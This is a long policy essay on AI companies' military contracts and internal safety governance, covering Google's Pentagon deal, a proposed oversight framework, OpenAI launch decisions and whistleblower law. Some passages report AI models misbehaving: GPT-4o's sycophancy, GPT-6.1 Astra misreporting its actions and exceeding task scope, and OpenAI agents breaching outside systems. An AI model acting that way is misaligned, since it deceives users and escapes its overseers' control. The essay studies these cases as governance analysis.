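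Turner later published the proposal as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The version he showed Google covered only the Fourteen Eyes, an informal group of Western countries that share intelligence. The published version covers more governments and is for any AI company. He used a language model to help with the legal wording. He says experts who reviewed earlier drafts suggested improvements but broadly approved.

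### Human control over force

The Framework's first standard bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. That person must be identifiable and legally accountable, and must form an independent judgment about the target and the risk to bystanders. The government must also name a commander responsible for the system's overall use.

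Someone who just clicks "approve" would not meet this standard. If a system proposes 600 targets in a ten-hour shift and two officers share the work, each has two minutes per target. That may be enough to recognise a radar station but not to find out who is inside a house. The Framework sets no minimum time. Company reviewers would judge each use separately, looking at the pace, the quality of the information and the design of the screen, because Turner did not want the company to dictate military procedures.

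The standard also covers force meant to injure or incapacitate, so it would apply to police as well as armies. It applies even if the company supplies only one component of a targeting system.

The standard exempts automated defences that shoot down missiles and drones already in flight, because waiting for a human decision could get people killed, but these defences may not attack the launchers. It also allows the military to use AI for logistics, for research that involves no live attacks, and for intelligence analysis that supports human targeting decisions.

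### Profiling people who are not suspects

The second standard stops the company's AI from turning bulk data into profiles, threat assessments or risk scores of people whom investigators have not already identified individually. Investigators would need facts about each person, not just about a group the person belongs to.

Bulk data includes records bought from data brokers, which lawyers found that OpenAI's first Pentagon contract had left out. An agency could not avoid the rule by saying it had never "collected" the data, because the rule would apply once the data entered a system where the company's AI processed it.

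A judge would have to approve the analysis of each individual who was on US soil, or who was a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere. Abroad, the military could analyse other named people who were subjects of lawful operations. In active war zones it could also use AI to find people it did not already know about, but any attack on them would have to meet the first standard. Nobody could become a subject of sustained analysis just because the AI had flagged them.

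Statistics that identify no one would still be allowed. Even so, this goes well beyond Anthropic's red line, which protects only Americans.

### How Google would have checked

If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", the Framework would require the customer to show the company its legal memoranda, the documents in which government lawyers explain why a planned use is lawful. The company could then turn down uses that were lawful but broke its standards. A neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, would verify compliance. The Framework has no rule for what happens if the two sides cannot agree on an auditor, so a reluctant customer could stall.

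The Framework also restricts where the AI may run. For work that might involve targeting or profiling, the company would have to host the model itself or keep a permanent connection to the customer's machines, so it could monitor use and suspend the service within 72 hours. On sealed networks, it would supply only narrow models for tasks such as translation, with other abilities removed as thoroughly as possible. The licences for these narrow models would expire after a year.

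### The review body

A seven-member body would review the contracts. The chief scientist would appoint all seven members, and at least four, a majority, would come from AI research. Two would come from the cloud business's public sector teams and would not review their own teams' deals. The seventh would come from another field, such as the law of war.

Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling would need a review before signing. Turner says he capped delays at ten days, but the published text gives reviewers ten business days once the paperwork is complete and lets them add ten more, so a review could take four weeks. Most other contracts could go ahead immediately and be checked afterwards.

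The body could not block a contract. Even if it found that a contract broke the standards, the chief scientist or chief executive could proceed after explaining why in writing. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would state how many times leaders had overruled the reviewers, who had done so, and whether the reviewers still disagreed. It would not include the findings or the leaders' explanations.

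Under the proposal, any employee assigned to a project could also ask whether it complied, and if leaders had overruled the reviewers, the company could not require that person to keep working on it. Six of the seven reviewers could take a dispute to a committee of the board, or five if it concerned the use of force. Turner included this power to appeal to the board partly so that he could give it up in negotiations.

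The body would have the final say only on whether the company could remove its monitoring tools or its ability to suspend the service.

### What Google signed

The Information had reported Google's proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons while the talks were still going on. The full agreement of April 2026 is not public, but the same outlet later reported some of its terms, and Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* and The Jerusalem Post repeated them:

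- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Neither side intends the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, and it "should not be used for" either purpose "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google gets no "right to control or veto" the government's lawful decisions about its operations.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

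The second term closely resembles the language Google had proposed. Google's draft is not public, so it is unclear whether Google asked for a firm prohibition and accepted "should not", or suggested the weaker wording itself.

"Appropriate" also leaves the Pentagon a lot of room. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said the phrase does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire, according to The Decoder. As written, the condition might also apply to surveillance, which would make mass surveillance acceptable as long as somebody supervised it.

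The promise to adjust filters is partly reasonable, because a commercial chatbot may refuse to discuss explosives and an army has to discuss them. Turner's Framework would also have let the company relax such refusals, but the company would have decided which ones. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought Google's contract seemed to require the company to remove any safeguard that stopped the Pentagon from doing something lawful.

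Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that the rest might undermine the guarantee.

### What the released records add

Google's deal amended an existing contract, according to Bloomberg News. A company spokesperson said the earlier agreement dated from November. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office had announced an award to Google of up to $200 million, one of four it gave to AI companies (CDAO, 2025). It is unclear whether the November agreement was part of that award.

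The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the four awards and published its findings in September 2026. Google had agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, advise on its AI strategy and run seminars on "responsible AI". All four contracts included language about refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Google's researchers were therefore objecting to a relationship that already involved much more than selling software.

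None of the Google documents released so far contains a "System Oversight" section like the one in OpenAI's February amendment. This is only weak evidence that Google has no such terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on Google's classified work. Censors blacked out OpenAI's whole section, so outsiders can't tell whether it gives the company any useful power.

### Stating an intention and accepting a duty

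A contract creates a duty when one side promises to do or not do something, usually with the word "shall" or "will". If the Pentagon agreed that it "shall not" use Gemini to monitor Americans in bulk, doing so would break the contract. Bullock argued that "should not" creates no such duty. The wording shows that both sides disapprove of the use, but the Pentagon could still do it without breaking the contract.

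Google could still quote the sentence in a complaint, and a court might use it to interpret an unclear term elsewhere in the contract. But Google would have trouble arguing that the sentence amounts to a ban when the agreement also gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

Turner wrote his standards mainly as company rules about what Google's AI "will not be used" for, so they would not have bound the Pentagon automatically either. Google would have had to get matching clauses into each contract to hold the customer to them.

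Even a firm duty does little unless the supplier can detect a breach and act on it. This is hard when the customer is the US government, because under ordinary procurement rules a contractor that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Compensation would be a poor remedy if the Pentagon profiled a million Americans, because Google would lose almost nothing. The people profiled would not be parties to the contract and would probably have no claim under it.

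Google's agreement may not follow the ordinary procurement rules. Tillipman describes Anthropic's award, from the same July 2025 group, as an "Other Transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement outside those rules. If Google's agreement is the same type, the company's rights in a dispute are whatever the two sides negotiated.

A right to terminate would give Google some leverage, since the Pentagon would not want to lose a tool it relied on. But Google could terminate only after it discovered a misuse, and it would have to withdraw the whole service over that one misuse. The government might also stop Google from withdrawing. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

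### What Google can see on a classified network

Google described the arrangement as API access, but how much the company can see depends on where the military's requests go. If they go to computers that Google runs, cleared staff could in principle examine the records and block a request. If Gemini runs inside a sealed military network, as Turner suspected, the records stay in that network.

The Next Web reported that the Pentagon can connect to Google's software on air-gapped networks, which have no link to the public internet. That supports Turner's guess. Managers had told staff that the access included "Google infrastructure", but the phrase could mean Google's own data centres or Google equipment installed in a government building.

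Putting cleared Google employees on the site would not necessarily solve the problem, because secret programmes divide information into compartments and a clearance does not give access to all of them. An engineer could keep the system running without learning what analysts asked it. In a July letter to Pichai and six other executives, Warren asked what their cleared staff could see of the queries, data and outputs, and whether the companies could stop a use that crossed a red line.

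Anthropic's experience shows that a binding restriction does not solve this problem. Its contract prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. But according to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

The Toda Peace Institute has proposed that legislators create independent technical bodies with security clearances to check that contractual safeguards work in classified systems. The most reasonable objection to letting Google do the checking is that a private company would see military secrets, and this proposal would avoid that. Turner's neutral auditor was a smaller version of the same idea, but it depended on the customer's consent.

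### One request under both sets of terms

Suppose a military counterintelligence office is worried about sabotage at a base in Texas. It buys a year of location records for two million phones, adds public social media posts, and asks Gemini to name and briefly profile the 500 owners most likely to threaten the base, none of whom was a suspect beforehand.

Turner's second standard would prohibit this. The purchased records are bulk data, and a ranked list of named people is individual profiling. A judge would also have had to approve the analysis of each person, because they are in the United States. The office could still ask how many phones pass the gate each hour or, with a court order, analyse one named suspect's records.

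The contract would have gone to the review body before signing because it involved intelligence work on people. Gemini would have run where Google could monitor it. If the monitoring had caught the request, Google could have suspended the service within 72 hours, although the Framework leaves that decision to the chief scientist and chief executive. But if Google's leaders had overruled the reviewers and signed without the standard, the office could have gone ahead. The main sign of this to other staff would have been a slightly higher number in the yearly report.

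Under the terms Google signed, the office's lawyers would need to conclude that the request was lawful. Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets the government analyse purchased data with AI, so the lawyers probably could reach that conclusion. Singling people out for their politics might violate the Constitution, but the office would say it was looking for saboteurs.

Google could object that this was domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon could answer that it was protecting a base, that an analyst had checked the list, and that the contract used only the words "should not". If Gemini refused the request, Google would have to help change the setting. On a sealed network, the Pentagon might ask Google to loosen a filter without Google learning about the 500 people. OpenAI could at least argue from the clause in its amended terms that mentions commercially acquired data.

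### Could the proposal have worked?

Turner wanted the government's legal opinions, an outside auditor and the ability to suspend the service in wartime. The Pentagon would almost certainly have refused these terms. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language and, as Tillipman quotes it, told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the memo, says the memo treated testing and other oversight as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. Anthropic had just lost its place for insisting on two limits narrower than Turner's.

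Turner accepted that the Pentagon would reject his terms and thought Google should then turn down the contract. He had said that refusing all classified work, as the employees demanded, was the wrong limit to set, but his own deployment rules would have kept general-purpose Gemini off sealed networks. Either demand might have lost Google much of the same business.

But the Pentagon's likely refusal does not explain why Google didn't adopt the oversight system. Google could have created a review body and told staff how often leaders overruled it without the Pentagon's permission, and still signed the same contract. Turner had told Hassabis that the oversight system could be considered separately from the two standards.

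The review body's lack of a veto is a more serious weakness. Turner was relying on leaders being embarrassed to overrule their own experts. Yet Pichai signed the April deal despite a public letter from more than 600 employees, so a count in an internal report might not have stopped him. The timing was also poor. The reviewers would report to the chief scientist before the company signed a contract, but most staff would see the count only in the yearly report, after the company had given up its strongest leverage. The count would be more useful against a renewal or the next contract.

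Turner also wanted a company lawyer to attend the reviewers' meetings so that attorney-client privilege would keep their findings out of lawsuits. This might have made the plan more attractive to Google, but it would also have kept the reasons from staff. A lawyer's presence does not automatically make a discussion privileged, so Google might have had less protection than the Framework promises.

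The design also depended heavily on Dean. As chief scientist, he would have appointed every reviewer, and he could have removed any of them with a written explanation or overruled their findings. Turner planned for Dean's departure by having the body's chair, whom Dean would have chosen, inherit his powers under the Framework, so the system could have continued after Dean left in August. But it needed someone with Dean's standing to start it, and Dean did not take up the idea.

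Tech Policy Press pointed out a similar weakness at Anthropic, where a new chief executive or board could quietly revise the company's contract language. Under Turner's Framework, Google could still have dissolved the review body, but doing so quietly would have been harder because it would first have had to give its AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

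## Decisions settled by a formal review or a written rule

Google already had some kind of ethics review for military projects when Turner proposed his review body. In February 2026, a month before his lunch with Dean, the company pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon drone contest after one of these reviews, apparently without anyone needing a petition or a senior sponsor. Three decisions at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 also depended less on who won the argument than on what the company's procedures allowed people to consider. In two of them, the procedures worked against the worried employees.

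### Google's exit from the drone-swarm contest

The Pentagon wanted software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by speaking, turning a word such as "left" into digital instructions. The later stages of the six-month contest went well beyond steering, calling for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for work covering "launch to termination".

Google entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest and was among the successful applicants. It told the government on February 11, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, that it would not continue. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed the withdrawal in late April. Internal records seen by its reporters showed that the decision followed an ethics review, although the official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

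A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had "decided not to pursue a bid" to concentrate on work where its models were most effective. That wording is odd, because Google had already entered the contest. The spokesperson did not address questions about the ethics review, according to the fuller text in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. A staff shortage is a possible reason for leaving, but it would not explain very well why Google changed its mind within weeks. Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, so the team apparently wanted to continue.

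It is unclear who the reviewers were, what standard they applied, or whether they could have stopped the bid themselves. The standard is especially unclear because Google had deleted its written limit on weapons a year earlier. The reviewers may have weighed the project's benefits against its risks, as the remaining principles required. Executives may also have expected trouble from staff if news got out that Google was building controls for armed drones.

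Anthropic applied for the same contest even though it had kept a written red line on fully autonomous weapons, while the company that had removed its limit withdrew. Anthropic had checked its proposal against the red line and found no conflict, since the work would have helped to develop and test the technology. The organisers did not select the proposal. A specific rule can make anything just outside it look acceptable. Reviewers with a broader brief can object to such a project, but they can also approve one that a specific rule would have stopped.

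Google could leave the contest easily. It presumably had no long-term contract to break, and it avoided criticising the Pentagon by citing resources as its reason. The proposal also described a particular military product, which gave reviewers something specific to assess. When Google signed its classified agreement in April, a spokesperson stressed that the company was providing access to its models, not developing custom ones for the Pentagon.

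The official explanation deprived Google employees who opposed the classified agreement of an argument. They could have cited the drone decision as a recent case in which Google had turned down military work on ethical grounds, but Bloomberg's story didn't appear until April 28, the day after Google signed. The drone contest went ahead without Google, and OpenAI, Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI were among those picked to compete.

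### The GPT-4o update that felt wrong

OpenAI had an elaborate review process in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

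OpenAI explained what had happened in an unusually frank post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To train a model like this, engineers have it write answers to a prompt, score the answers on several measures, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, they added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

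For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main measure and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main measure counts for 90 per cent, the honest answer wins 7.6 to 6.3. If the two measures count equally, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because people who enjoy flattery will reward it in a trial just as they do with the thumbs-up button. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), which it used more to track progress than to stop a release, but no pre-launch test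 for sycophancy.

For the last check, experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the numbers were favourable. They released it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and a company that stopped every launch because a few people disliked a model's tone would release very little. OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, whether any of them asked for a delay, or who made the decision. The testers had a vague but useful suspicion, to which OpenAI gave little weight compared with figures that turned out to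 be misleading. Executives probably did not ignore a clear warning from researchers.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would formally treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or people's impressions, even when user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an extra trial phase with volunteer users for some launches.

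Under the new rule, a tester with similar doubts no longer has to persuade a manager that impressions should count. The two may still disagree about whether a particular impression is serious enough, and the manager will usually win. OpenAI also wrote the rule and can change it. But the testers' position has improved, because the update embarrassed the company in public and not because they argued their case better.

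### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal on September 28, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the company had dropped the model because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

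Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. The first was honesty, because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. The second was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Asked to tidy a shared folder, for example, such a model might delete a colleague's files without checking and then report that it had only renamed them.

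Jain said the model was less lazy and had improved in other ways, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that OpenAI would work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one.

The bar was probably not one of the danger thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that lies about which files it deleted does far less harm than that. The framework mentions deception in a list of areas OpenAI is still researching, but there it mainly calls for safeguards that can withstand a deceptive model.

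The rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update fits much better, since it lists deception as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI had also recently made its alignment tests stricter. It described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" when it released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, meaning a model had to pass before OpenAI's own staff could use it. Jain did not say in published remarks which of these rules applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, so linking either one to that model is an inference.

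It is also unclear who made the final decision. If OpenAI followed the procedure in its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group only made a recommendation, and Sam Altman or his delegate could have released the model anyway. Jain explained the decision to the press, but this does not show she could have made it alone.

Altman had other reasons to be cautious that month. According to Stanciuc, one of OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June, and in July its agents had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had since suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools. Altman had also joined Dario Amodei and others in calling for slower AI development. If he had released a model known to exceed its instructions and it broke into something, he would have struggled to defend himself.

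Shelving the model also did OpenAI fairly little harm. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and customers could keep using it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a later model, on November 17. The company lost one release and a few weeks, whereas it could have lost the customer by giving up a government contract.

The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra were in a stronger position than Jan Leike's superalignment team had been when it asked for computing power, because they had results from tests that the company had already agreed to take seriously. An executive who wanted to release the model would have had to explain why a failed test did not matter. Leike's team had a promise that nobody had defined precisely, and executives refused its requests without having to explain away a comparable test result.

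### The user OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI has human reviewers look at conversations in which users seem to intend harm, and the reviewers can involve the police. About a dozen employees discussed the user's messages. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

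OpenAI suspended the account but did not report the user. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the company's threshold for reporting a user, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, allegedly killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge: the suspect's mother and stepbrother, and five students and an educational assistant at a school. The attack injured at least 25 others, and police found the suspect dead at the school. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack.

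Summaries of the Journal's report differ on who decided not to alert the authorities. The Decoder attributes the decision to management, while *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes it to the employees. The Decoder's version fits better with the fact that some employees appealed to senior managers. In both versions, the company justified the decision by citing the threshold.

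The threshold required the danger to be both credible and imminent, and imminence was very hard to show early. The attack came more than seven months after the conversations. Even if employees had convinced every manager that the danger was credible, they would still have had to show that it was imminent. A rule like this excludes many of the warnings that would give the police the most time to act.

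There are good reasons for a high threshold. People write about violence because they are working on a novel, playing a game or angry with someone. Suppose reviewers looked at 10,000 such accounts in a year and five of the users later attacked somebody. If OpenAI reported all 10,000 users, the police would receive 9,995 reports about people who would not attack anyone, and would learn a great deal about their private conversations. The police might send armed officers to some of their homes. A fixed rule also gives users some protection from a reviewer's prejudices.

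The decision also looks easier in hindsight than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its staff have had similar debates about users who then harmed no one. The police might not have prevented the shooting even if OpenAI had called them in June.

But the threshold seems to have worked poorly for a case that divided the people who had read the messages. OpenAI could, for example, have required staff to send such cases to an outside threat-assessment specialist, with less personal information than a full police report would contain. The worried employees would then have had somewhere to take the disagreement. Instead, they had to persuade managers to make an exception, and any manager who preferred not to act could point to the policy.

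After the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would make changes if the company did not do so very quickly. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, instead of letting each company set its own.

OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible and would have reported the account under the new criteria. In April, Altman wrote in a letter published in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

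Under the new rule, the employees who wanted to call the police would therefore have gotten their way with the same information they had when they were overruled. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI rewrote the rule only after the harm was public, though this time a government was also threatening to impose its own.

### What California's SB 53 protects

An employee who loses an argument like this might want to take it to someone outside the company. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some of those who do.

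The law protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken this law. The company may not punish them for the report or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report.

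SB 53 also requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give these employees a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, but withhold each report from any officer or director accused in it. Anthropic had promised its staff something similar before the law required it.

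The protection is narrow because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI must also contribute in one of a few ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
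- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The GPT-4o update would not have qualified, because sycophancy is not on this list. The Tumbler Ridge account would not have qualified either, even if a reviewer had foreseen the attack exactly, because the number of dead and injured known from the first reports was below the threshold and a person carried out the attack. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer, since a more capable model that ignored its instructions might escape control or attack a computer network. If OpenAI had decided to release the model and a tester had reasonable grounds to expect harm on that scale, the law would probably have protected the tester's report.

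The law doesn't cover most of the contract disputes. Mass surveillance can do great damage to a society without killing anyone or destroying any property. Autonomous weapons could kill more than 50 people, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The Pentagon's contracts allow any lawful use, so most of the uses the researchers feared would fall under this exception. An employee could still report a strike they had reasonable cause to think was unlawful, if it met the law's other conditions, but they would probably never find out about it if the system ran on a classified network.

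SB 53 would also not protect many of the people who signed the petitions, because their jobs do not involve managing safety incidents. It does not protect employees for signing an open letter or talking to a journalist, the methods they relied on most in 2018 and 2026. Other employment laws may protect some of these actions.

Turner's second worry about Google's contract might have come closer to qualifying. He feared that a future model running inside a sealed military network could act against its users with nobody trained to notice. The law does cover concerns about losing control of an AI, but he would have needed evidence of a specific and substantial danger. A general worry about weak supervision might not have been enough.

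Employees can also report that their company has broken the act, without showing that a catastrophe is likely. A large developer has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI, for example, says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will not deploy a model until the remaining risks are at acceptable levels. If executives released a model before then, a safety researcher could report the breach to the attorney general.

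This gives some of a company's safety promises more force than Altman's assurance to Amodei about the merge-and-assist clause had. But it covers only the promises in the company's framework, and OpenAI's framework does not contain its red lines on surveillance and weapons. The company can also revise its framework. OpenAI says its lawyers oversee revisions and that it will publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it.

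Even a protected report does not oblige a company to delay releasing a model or signing a contract. The company only has to update the employee once a month, and OpenAI agreed to the framework of its Pentagon deal in about a day.

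## What the cases have in common, and why agreement in private rarely reaches the contract

In nine well-documented decisions, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had to choose between something it wanted and a limit or promise that conflicted with it. Employees or founders lobbied in at least seven of them.

| Case | Request | Senior sponsor | What the sponsor did | Stage | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
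| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and stop military work | No clear one | Dean voiced reservations about autonomous weapons | Signed, with an end date | Heavy press coverage, academics' letter | Google let the contract expire |
| DeepMind's independence, to 2021 | Legal separation from Google | Hassabis and his cofounders | Negotiated for years | After the sale to Google | Very little | Google refused |
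| DeepMind staff letter, 2024 | Cut off military customers | None known | DeepMind's leaders reassured staff | In force | Some press coverage | Google had met no demand after three months |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 | Keep the merge-and-assist promise | Amodei | Made it his top demand | Closing | None known | Microsoft got a veto over mergers |
| OpenAI's safety computing power, 2023–24 | Deliver the promised 20 per cent | Sutskever, until late 2023 | Co-led the team | Public pledge, no contract | Little until the team had gone | OpenAI dissolved the team |
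| Google and the drone contest, 2026 | None known | None known | Nothing known; an ethics review came first | Bidding | None known | Google withdrew |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | None known from staff | Amodei | Refused to drop two limits | Renegotiation | Government threats | Anthropic kept the limits and became a "supply-chain risk" |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's demands | None needed | Altman reopened the surveillance terms himself | Just signed | Customers, lawyers and press | New surveillance wording, no change on weapons |
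| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Sign nothing that crosses two red lines | Dean | Signed a court brief for Anthropic; no known threat to resign | Negotiation | Press coverage, no customer revolt | Google signed with "should not" |

Staff won part of what they wanted in two of the seven, Maven and OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Both times the press was already covering the dispute and the company could concede without giving up much. Nine decisions are too few to prove much, and the public learned of most of them through leaks, lawsuits and resignations, so the sample over-represents disputes that escalated. But they show where an explanation that fits one company fails at another.

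### Who signs, and who has read the text

Employees often lobby someone who does not sign the contract. Jeff Dean did not run Google Cloud, and neither did the DeepMind leaders who received the 2024 letter, so their sympathy could help only if they persuaded another executive. People who work on responsible AI, which includes checking products for bias and other harms, describe a similar dependence on rank. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations. Several thought their own seniority was why colleagues listened to their concerns. Asked about autonomy, a data scientist who volunteered for this work replied, "More senior people are making the decisions."

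Reaching the person who signs the contract, or even winning their agreement, does not guarantee that the wording will change. In 2019 Dario Amodei took his demand straight to Sam Altman, who agreed to it, but the Microsoft deal still contained a provision that undercut it. The Maven petitioners wrote to Sundar Pichai, and the policy did not change for two months. But the limits that got furthest into a Pentagon contract, Anthropic's two restrictions and OpenAI's March clauses, both had a chief executive negotiating for them. A willing signatory therefore seems close to necessary for changing the wording.

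Staff also tend to join decisions late. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams often consulted these staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any serious objection meant a delay. Interviewees had better experiences when they saw a product at the design stage.

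Timing only partly explains which objections changed a contract. Alex Turner began two months before Google signed and got no binding provision. OpenAI's staff objected after their company had signed, and the surveillance wording changed within days. One difference is that OpenAI had published part of its contract by then, so lawyers could point out that it lacked a sentence about purchased data. Google's staff had no draft, so they could describe what they feared but not which words to change. Access to the text doesn't explain every case either, because Amodei read the Microsoft terms and still lost.

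### Agreement that costs nothing

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found their co-workers pleasant and willing to help. One, whom they call Kate, described the usual response as "I'm happy to help you. I'm happy to participate." But many of the staff's recommendations were not carried out. The researchers explain this as decoupling, a sociological term for when an organisation's stated policies become disconnected from what its people do, or from the results. They also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

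An executive gives up nothing immediately by agreeing with a principle, but when the executive asks for a contract clause, the customer may want something in return or refuse to sign. A former ethics worker told the interviewers that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem might hold up a launch. Altman's assurance to Amodei fits this pattern, as does the Google managers' assurance to Turner that the company's leaders cared about these issues too.

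Anthropic is the best counterexample. Its restrictions were already in the contract when the Pentagon demanded their removal. Anthropic had treated them as a condition of sale from the start, before the customer expected anything else. Setting terms that early is much easier than adding a restriction to a deal that a sales team has nearly finished.

Even a written promise can be undermined by another clause or dropped later. Microsoft's veto undercut OpenAI's charter, and Google deleted the weapons and surveillance limits in its AI principles after less than seven years. Most requests, however, never reached the text, and these examples don't explain why.

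Private assurances are also weak because they depend on particular people staying in their jobs, and a successor may not know that an assurance was given. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. AI companies also reorganise at the top. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and in August 2026 Dean left and Demis Hassabis changed jobs.

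### What the sponsor risks

Fear for their careers is a good explanation for ordinary engineers' silence. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviews with 21 of them. Military use was the most common concern, mentioned by 17 people. The respondents had volunteered, so the figures cannot show how common such concerns are among engineers generally. Asked what made it harder to act, people named their families, debts and visas. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on US work visas who lose a job have very little time to find another before they must leave the country. Another, who worked in the aid sector, raised a concern, and a director told him that his career there was "pretty much over".

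None of this describes Dean, who could leave Google after 27 years and have its parent company invest in his start-up. If money were the main obstacle, the richest people should have been the boldest, but the three people publicly known to have resigned over the 2026 contract were all less senior than Dean.

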